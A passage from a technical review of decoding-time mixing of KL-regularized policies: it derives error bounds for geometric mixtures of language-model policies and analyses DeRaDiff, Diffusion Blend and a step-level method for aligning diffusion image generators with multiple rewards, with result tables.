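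The factor exp(C) appears because the proof replaces a geometric mean with the larger arithmetic mean, then divides by a normalizer that may be as small as exp(−C). Shi and colleagues regard C as a small constant because developers limit how far a model moves from its reference, but it isn't always small for whole responses. Son and colleagues measured a divergence of 336 between a GRPO-tuned model and its reference, although they measured KL(π‖π_ref), which runs in the opposite direction from the divergence that C bounds. If C were that large, exp(C) would have 146 digits.

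The simpler bound of 2βL, which follows from the shortfall formula, avoids this factor. Its argument extends to weights of any sign and any sum, provided that the developer has the exact reference model, so that its residual exponent adds no error. Write p_w for the exact mixture, π_w for the mixture of the trained policies, and

d(y) = Σ_i w_i · ( log π_i(y) − log p_i(y) )

for the error before normalization. The size of d(y) is at most L · Σ_i |w_i|, and normalizing adds at most the same amount again, so

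KL(π_w‖p_w) ≤ 2L · Σ_i |w_i|

For weights of (5, −4), the bound is 18L, and the loss of reward is at most 18βL.

For small errors, the true loss is smaller still. Writing the divergence as an average over π_w gives

KL(π_w‖p_w) = log E_{π_w}[ exp( E_{π_w}[d] − d(y) ) ]

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, bounds the right side by one eighth of the squared width of the range of d. The width is at most 2L · Σ_i |w_i|, so the divergence is at most ½ (L · Σ_i |w_i|)². With weights that sum to one and L = 0.1, this is 0.005, compared with 0.2 from the simpler bound. In the example with four responses, C is 0.69, so the bound of Shi and colleagues is 0.40.

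For long texts, even the better bounds guarantee a small loss only if the models are very accurate, because errors at each token can add up. If each next-token log probability is off by up to 0.01, a response of 200 tokens may be off by L = 2, and the squared bound then allows a loss of 2β. This worst case is unlikely, since errors at different tokens or in different models may partly cancel, but none of the bounds accounts for that.

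Training without a KL penalty can remove the information needed for mixing. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses that score (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (½, ½) on two rewards. Without a penalty, the policy for the first reward always gives the first response, and the policy for the second always gives the second. At equal weights, the last response is best. If the last two responses swapped scores, the two tuned policies would not change, so no method that uses only those policies can determine which response to choose. With a KL penalty, both policies give the better of these two responses a higher probability. As β shrinks, these probabilities become tiny, and ordinary training errors can exceed the difference between them.

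Shi and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect training by stopping it early. They tuned Mistral-7B with DPO separately for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopped each run after three epochs (passes through the data), and combined the three models with equal weights. They repeated this with other penalties in place of KL. A separate reward model scored responses to 200 prompts on the three trained attributes and on correctness and coherence. The table gives the averages over all five attributes.

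| Penalty in training | MOD | Averaged parameters | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.52 | 57.78 | 58.95 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 59.41 | 57.59 | 58.48 |
| 0.3-divergence | 56.02 | 54.43 | 57.19 |
| 0.5-divergence | 56.39 | 51.71 | 56.85 |

The first two rows used the weighted sum of log probabilities, which is exact for the KL penalty and approximate for the Jensen-Shannon penalty. The other two rows used the rules for their own penalties. With the KL penalty, the mixture scored higher than every single model on all five attributes, even the one that model was tuned for. If the single models had been exactly optimal for the measured rewards, the mixture could have done this only by moving further from the reference. A more likely explanation is that the models were still far from their optima and mixing canceled some of their errors, though the margins are small for 200 prompts.

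## Image generators: mixing Gaussian denoising steps

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, x_T. At each step, the network computes a mean from the current noisy image x_t and the prompt, and the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} from a Gaussian around that mean. The last draw, x_0, is the finished image. Here, a policy is a probability density over finished images, and denoising steps take the place of tokens.

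The closed form and the mixture formula hold for densities if we replace the sums with integrals. An appendix to *DeRaDiff* shows this for the closed form. Densities depend on the scale of measurement. If we record brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, every model's density at a given image changes by the same factor. Since the exponents in the mixture sum to one, the mixture's density changes by that factor too, so the mixture is the same distribution over images on either scale.

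### Products of Gaussians

Suppose several Gaussians have means μ_j, variances σ_j² and exponents e_j, where the exponents include the residual exponent of the reference. The logarithm of their product is

−½ Σ_j e_j (x − μ_j)²/σ_j² = −½ P x² + (Σ_j e_j μ_j/σ_j²) · x + constant, where P = Σ_j e_j/σ_j²

If P is positive, this is the logarithm of another Gaussian, with variance 1/P and mean (1/P) · Σ_j e_j μ_j/σ_j². The new precision (the inverse of the variance) is therefore the sum of the old precisions weighted by the exponents, and the new mean is the average of the old means, each weighted by its exponent times its precision.

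When all the variances equal σ², P is 1/σ² because the exponents sum to one. The variance doesn't change, and the mean becomes

μ_w = Σ_i w_i μ_i + (1 − W) μ_ref = μ_ref + Σ_i w_i (μ_i − μ_ref)

Each tuned model shifts the mean away from the reference mean, and the mixture adds these shifts, each multiplied by its weight. With μ_ref = 0, μ_1 = 1, μ_2 = −0.5 and weights of (1, 1), the mean is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the reference factor in the mixture, the same weights would give a mean of 0.25 and half the original variance.

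With unequal variances, P can be negative. Suppose the reference has variance 1 and the aligned model has variance 4. The mixture with exponent λ on the aligned model has precision

(1 − λ) + λ/4 = 1 − ¾λ

The mixture's variance is 4 at λ = 1 and 10 at λ = 1.2. The aligned model's implied reward grows with the square of the distance from the center, and from λ = 4/3 on, the KL penalty can't offset that growth, so the mixture does not exist. If the aligned model is narrower than the reference, the mixture exists for every positive λ but may not exist for a negative one.

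*DeRaDiff* warns that λ above 1 may make the variance invalid. An invalid variance can't explain the worse images it found at large λ, because the noise schedule gave both models the same variance at each step, which makes P positive for every λ.

Image generators already extrapolate in this way. In classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt, subtracts the unprompted prediction from the prompted one, and adds γ times this difference to the unprompted prediction. With equal variances, each step is a geometric mixture with exponent γ on the prompted model and 1 − γ on the unprompted one. The *DeRaDiff* tests used γ = 5 for the larger of their two models, so the exponents were 5 and −4 before any mixing with an aligned model.

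### From finished images to single steps

*DeRaDiff* starts by applying DeRa's mixture to distributions over finished images, with exponent λ on the aligned model and 1 − λ on the reference. Nobody can evaluate these models' densities directly, because each is an integral over all the sequences of noisy images that could lead to the finished image. *DeRaDiff* therefore mixes the two models' Gaussians at each denoising step, using the same exponents, and draws the next noisy image from the result.

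Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, had already worked out what the exact steps would be. For a reward r, let h(x_t) be the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the finished images that the reference model would make from x_t. The optimal policy for finished images then has steps

π*(x_{t−1}|x_t) = π_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t) · h(x_{t−1})/h(x_t)

If the steps are small, log h is nearly linear over the width of one step. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance, so the optimal step is the reference step with its mean shifted by σ² times the gradient of log h. This result assumes that the starting noise carries almost no information about the finished image.

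For two rewards with weights that sum to one, the exact shift requires h_w, the average of exp((w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/β). Mixing the two tuned models step by step instead gives the shift for h_1^{w_1} · h_2^{w_2}, which differs because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Cheng and colleagues approximate log h by the average reward divided by β, which is linear in the reward. Their method, diffusion blending, therefore adds the tuned models' shifts in proportion to the weights. When the variances are equal, this is the same as the Gaussian mixture. The same approximation also handles a change of β.

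They also bound the error in the replacement. The error is small when the noisy image nearly determines the reward, as it does late in denoising, and it can be large when β is small. If the reward equals a function of the noisy image plus independent noise, the error disappears because log h and the average reward then differ only by a constant.

Expanding the logarithms to second order shows the direction of the error in the mixture:

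w_1 log h_1 + w_2 log h_2 − log h_w ≈ w_1 w_2 · Var(r_1 − r_2 | x_t)/(2β²)

Step-by-step mixing thus favors noisy images that could still become images with either high r_1 and low r_2 or the reverse. Token-by-token mixing has the same bias toward tokens that lead to disagreement between r_1 and r_2. For a single model mixed with its reference, the right side becomes λ(1 − λ) · Var(r_1 | x_t)/(2β²), which changes sign at λ = 1.

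*DeRaDiff* also extends its method to several rewards. Its formula for finished images correctly gives the reference an exponent of 1 − W, but its derivation of the Gaussian step leaves the reference out, so the mean and variance are correct only if the weights sum to one. For weights of (1, 1) in the example above, the published formulas give a mean of 0.25 and half the variance. The correct formulas add (1 − W)/σ_ref² to the precision and (1 − W) μ_ref/σ_ref² to the sum that determines the mean. The mistake doesn't show up in the experiments because they mix only one aligned model with its reference.

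### Tests at other KL coefficients

*DeRaDiff* tested its method on two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. It tuned SDXL with a version of DPO for diffusion models at six KL coefficients from 500 to 10,000. (These are on the training method's own scale, and only their ratios matter here.) It then used each tuned model in turn as an anchor, choosing λ to imitate the other five. Three automatic scorers rated images for 500 prompts. PickScore and HPS v2 predict which images people prefer, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt.

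The table shows the results for SDXL with the β = 2,000 model as the anchor. Each entry gives the retrained model's average score, then the mixture's.

| Target β | λ | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 / 0.2243 | 0.2869 / 0.2852 | 0.3628 / 0.3643 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 / 0.2296 | 0.2919 / 0.2918 | 0.3757 / 0.3738 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 / 0.2312 | 0.2916 / 0.2911 | 0.3763 / 0.3751 |
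| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 / 0.2309 | 0.2910 / 0.2902 | 0.3751 / 0.3752 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 / 0.2305 | 0.2903 / 0.2897 | 0.3752 / 0.3751 |

Over all pairs of SDXL models, the average error was 0.15 to 0.43 percent of the mean score for λ below 1, depending on the scorer, and 1.3 to 2.1 percent for λ above 1. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the ranges were 0.33 to 0.45 percent and 0.9 to 2.1 percent.

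These percentages make the agreement look closer than it is, because the scores hardly vary. The anchor scored 0.2313, 0.2921 and 0.3752. If we guess that the three models with larger coefficients score the same as the anchor, our average error is about as small as the mixture's on PickScore and CLIP, and nearly twice as large on HPS v2. The result at β = 500 is more informative, because the retrained model was clearly worse than the anchor on all three scores. The mixture predicted each drop, although it exaggerated the one in PickScore.

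Another test went in the opposite direction, starting from badly overtuned SDXL models. Tuning at low values of β had distorted the contrast and color of their images. The researchers mixed these models with the reference model to imitate the β = 2,000 model, which was not overtuned. They compared the mixtures' images with that model's images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between two sets of images by comparing statistics of their features.

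| Anchor β | λ | FID before mixing | FID after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

Mixing removed much of the distortion from the two worst models. FID is well above zero even for two small sets of images from the same model, so part of the remaining distance probably comes from using only 1,000 prompts. Comparing two sets from the β = 2,000 model would have shown how much. The researchers also caution that a mixture and a retrained model can get similar scores but produce images that look different.

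Searching for a good coefficient with mixtures saves a great deal of computation here, because tuning SDXL once took about 336 GPU-hours.

### Blending two rewards

Cheng and colleagues tested mixtures of models tuned for different rewards. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with reinforcement learning at β = 0.1, once for ImageReward, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, and once for VILA, which scores aesthetic quality. They trained on only 25 prompts about colored objects, such as a green banana, so that the tuned models would come close to their optima, and tested them on 1,000 similar prompts. They also retrained a model for each weighting of the two rewards. Each table entry gives the ImageReward score, then the VILA score.

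| Weight on ImageReward | Retrained | Averaged parameters | Blended | One model per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 / 0.38 | −0.20 / 0.23 | 0.05 / 0.38 | 0.07 / 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 / 0.14 | −0.12 / −0.04 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 / −0.11 | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.36 / −0.01 | 0.37 / −0.04 |

At equal weights, blending and retraining have the same weighted score, 0.24. The two single-reward models score only 0.12 and 0.14 by that measure, so choosing between them at random for each image would do much worse, unlike in the language experiments with three rewards. At the other two weightings, retraining beats blending, and so does the single model for the more heavily weighted reward, by 0.01 to 0.02. All these scores are again raw rewards, without the KL penalty.

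Averaging the parameters did worst throughout, and its disadvantage grew with the number of rewards. With two rewards, the gain from blending was 3.3 times the gain from averaging, and with four it was 8.2 times.

The column "One model per step" shows a faster version, in which the sampler runs one tuned model at each step instead of all of them, picking it at random with probabilities equal to the weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many small steps, the noisy images at every stage have the same distribution as under blending. Picking again at every step gives the geometric mixture because the shifts average out over many steps, whereas picking once per image would give the arithmetic mixture. The random choice adds some variance, but this shrinks with the square of the step size, faster than the variance of the ordinary noise, which is proportional to the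 step size. An image took 5.64 seconds this way, compared with 11.11 for full blending and 5.46 for a single model. The method doesn't work for λ above 1, because one exponent is then negative and can't be used as a probability.

For a single reward, Cheng and colleagues mixed the model tuned on ImageReward with the untuned one at different values of λ. The average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each coefficient, including some with λ above 1.

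### An objective defined one step at a time

In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) object that both earlier methods drop terms of unknown size, and claim that their own method adds no approximation error. Their objective is new, but they say the sampler is the same as *DeRaDiff*'s and reduces to diffusion blending when the variances are equal.

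Let Q(x_{t−1}) be the average reward of the finished images that the reference would make from x_{t−1}. For each noisy image x_t, Zhang and colleagues choose the distribution π of the next one to maximize

E_π[Q(x_{t−1})] − β · KL(π‖π_ref(·|x_t))

This is the usual KL-penalized problem with Q in place of the reward, so its optimum is π_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t) · exp(Q(x_{t−1})/β), normalized. Q is an average under the reference model, and that model doesn't depend on the weights, so the Q for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the separate Qs. The product formula is therefore exact at every step. The paper states it for non-negative weights that sum to one, but if the reference gets the residual exponent, the same argument covers any weights for which the mixture exists.

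The claim of no approximation error is correct for this step-level objective, but its optimum generally isn't the optimum for finished images. The optimum for finished images uses log h, the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), where the step-level optimum uses Q/β, the average of r/β. Cheng and colleagues also replace log h with Q/β, but they count the difference as an error, while Zhang and colleagues make it part of the objective's definition. The two optima agree at the last denoising step, when the next image is the finished one, but can differ at earlier steps.

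The closed form for a single step comes from work on language models, so we can use the four-response example to compare the objectives. Suppose again that A and B begin with the token x, and C and D with the token y. At equal weights, the average combined reward under the reference is log 4 = 1.39 after x and log 3 = 1.10 after y. The step-level optimum therefore gives x a probability of 2/3.

| | A | B | C | D | J_w |
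|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for whole responses | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.409 | 0.045 | 1.482 |
| Step-level optimum | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 1.451 |

The best response, C, is no longer the most likely, because the step-level objective scores y as if the reference would choose the next token. After y, the reference chooses C only half the time, while the tuned policy chooses it nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that maximizing their objective improves on the pretrained model in expectation, which is weaker than being optimal for finished images.

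Their theorem also assumes that each single-reward model is optimal for the step-level objective. In the experiments, they tuned the models with DPOK, the reinforcement learning method Cheng and colleagues also used. DPOK maximizes the reward of the finished image minus the sum of the KL penalties over all steps. That sum equals the penalty for finished images plus a penalty for changing how the model arrives at each image, and the second part can be zero. Apart from the effect of the starting noise, the ideal result of this training is therefore the optimum for finished images, so the guarantee of no approximation error doesn't apply to mixtures of these models.

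The experiments again mixed versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned for ImageReward and VILA, with 32 images for each of 25 test prompts, but this time the models had different variances. The setting η, which multiplies the noise's standard deviation in the usual sampler, was 0.8 for the ImageReward model and 1.0 for the VILA model. The ImageReward model's variance is therefore 0.64 times the VILA model's, and at equal mixing weights its mean has 61 percent of the influence on the mixture's mean.

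Such a difference is hard to reconcile with a single reference model. Changing a Gaussian's variance from 1 to 0.64 gives a KL divergence of 0.043 per coordinate, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally denoises an array of 16,384 numbers. At their KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be about 70 units of reward at every step, while the average scores differ by less than one. It makes more sense to treat each model as tuned from the pretrained generator run at that model's noise level. The references then differ, and the product is optimal for a penalty toward their geometric mixture.

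| Weight on ImageReward | Mixture (ImageReward / VILA) | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 / 0.02 | 0.65 / −0.12 |

The untuned model scored 0.22 and −0.15. The mixture did at least as well as parameter averaging on both rewards at every weighting, but took twice as long to run. Zhang and colleagues left diffusion blending out of the comparison because it requires equal variances, and they didn't retrain a model on the weighted reward. The scores therefore support mixing steps over averaging parameters, but they don't measure how far the mixture is from the optimum of either objective.
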